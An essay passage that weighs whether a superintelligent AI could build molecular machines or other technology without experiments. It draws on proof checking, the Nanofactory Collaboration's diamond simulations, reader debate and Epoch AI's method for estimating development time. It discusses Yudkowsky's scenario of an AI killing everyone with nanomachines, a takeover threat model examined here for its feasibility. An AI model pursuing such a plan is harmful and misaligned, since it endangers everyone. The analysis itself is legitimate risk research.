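In mathematics, people can establish that a first attempt is correct before anyone relies on it. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps. AI systems now write proofs in this form. They may fail thousands of times before they succeed, but the checker rejects the failed attempts, which use only computing time.

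Having a computer check every step of a proof largely removes the risk of a mistake in the reasoning. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof was so long that a panel of referees, after years of work, would say only that they were 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014. A 1% chance of error would be far too high in an argument that a bomb will not ignite the atmosphere.

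Engineers can use the same method for software, because a computer program also follows exact rules. But a proof shows only that the program does what its specification requires. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in December 1999, probably because its software treated the jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. A correct proof that the engines would stop when the leg sensors signalled a landing would not have prevented the crash. Someone would also have had to know about the jolt and account for it in the specification.

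A superintelligence could succeed on the first attempt at the parts of a plan that follow exact, known rules. Better thinking could also reveal gaps in a specification, but it could not always supply the measurements needed to fill them.

### Molecular machines without experiments

Molecular machines are a harder case because designers have to rely on approximate calculations. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI kills everyone with such machines, focusing on those made of diamond-like materials.

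In the early 2000s the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to build objects by placing atoms mechanically, a few at a time. They hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all their published work was theory and simulation. In one study, they simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Their best version failed four times out of five, but in a later, more detailed simulation it worked every time.

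titotal doubted the second result because it required the atoms to end up in a state with more energy. A reader replied that the simple comparison left out the atoms' vibrations, which could change which state they preferred. An experiment could have settled the question, but nobody managed to do one. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who led the project's only experimental team, gave up on diamond after ten months. The surface was so hard to image that the team could not have told whether the atoms were in the right place.

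titotal concludes that the calculations were useless in practice, and that theorists could hardly have foreseen the problem. At the current rate of research, titotal would not expect such factories for at least 60 years, if they are possible at all. AI might speed up the work, but people would still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed.

However, the tool might still have worked despite the imaging problem, because a designer whose calculations were accurate enough could, in principle, place the atoms without seeing them. But it would be hard to know whether the calculations were accurate enough. An AI could check its methods against published measurements of other molecules, but some of those measurements are wrong, and the check proves less the less those molecules resemble the new machine. Searching harder for a good design also makes the AI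 more likely to choose one that its calculations overrate (the optimizer's curse), unless it also gets better at judging where those calculations fail.

The required accuracy also depends on the size of the machine. If building it takes a million steps, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that every step succeeds is only about 37%. Living cells manage far more steps than that because they detect and repair many of their mistakes. A designer could copy this, but the repair mechanism would also have to work the first time.

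Some readers thought the essay missed the real disagreement, since it looked mainly at the next decade and assumed AI would not rapidly improve itself. One noted that having to wait weeks or months for a simulation would hardly stop a patient AI. Another pointed out that evolution has already produced complicated molecular machinery, so designers could start from biology instead of diamond. Biology does show that some such machines are possible, but evolution needed billions of years of trials to produce them.

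Readers also disagreed about what it would mean if the diamond design were impossible. One compared the argument to a warning that a saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boilers. Even if engineers showed that the boilers were safe, this reader argued, the saboteur might find another way. Another replied that people presumably chose the boilers because they seemed the clearest example, so ruling them out should reduce the fear at least slightly. This seems right, and the fear should fall further if the other methods depend on the same kind of untested calculation.

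Neither side has shown whether a superintelligence could design molecular machines without experiments. The protein results suggest that today's AI could not, because about half of its best designs fail even in a field with a huge collection of solved examples. They are much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system could do.

### Estimating difficulty one technology at a time

Epoch AI suggests a way to make such disagreements more precise. It argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but much less about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers define one technology concretely, state their assumptions about the AI (such as how many copies there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control), and then estimate how long developing it would take.

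Suppose 10,000 AIs, each as good as the best chemists and thinking 100 times as fast as a person, are trying to build a machine that can place 1,000 atoms in any chosen pattern. In one year they do as much thinking as a million chemists. But if they need 20 experiments in sequence and each takes ten months, the work will still take almost 17 years. If they could learn the same things from two experiments, it would take 20 months. People who disagree about when the machine will be built can then argue about how many experiments the work requires and how quickly an AI could do them.

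Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this kind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that robots could build and estimated that its capacity could double within weeks.

Epoch AI suggests that researchers start with something easier to imagine than a superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. This is its reply to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If those AIs could develop the technology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they would fail, a superintelligence might still succeed, but researchers would learn what it would have to do better.

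Researchers could also test the disagreement directly by asking AI systems to predict the results of chemistry experiments that nobody has run, registering the predictions, and then doing the experiments. They would begin with molecules similar to well-studied ones and move on to stranger ones. People who think a superintelligence could design molecular machines without experiments should expect AI systems' accuracy on strange molecules to keep improving until it nearly matches their accuracy on familiar ones, while critics should expect a large gap to remain.
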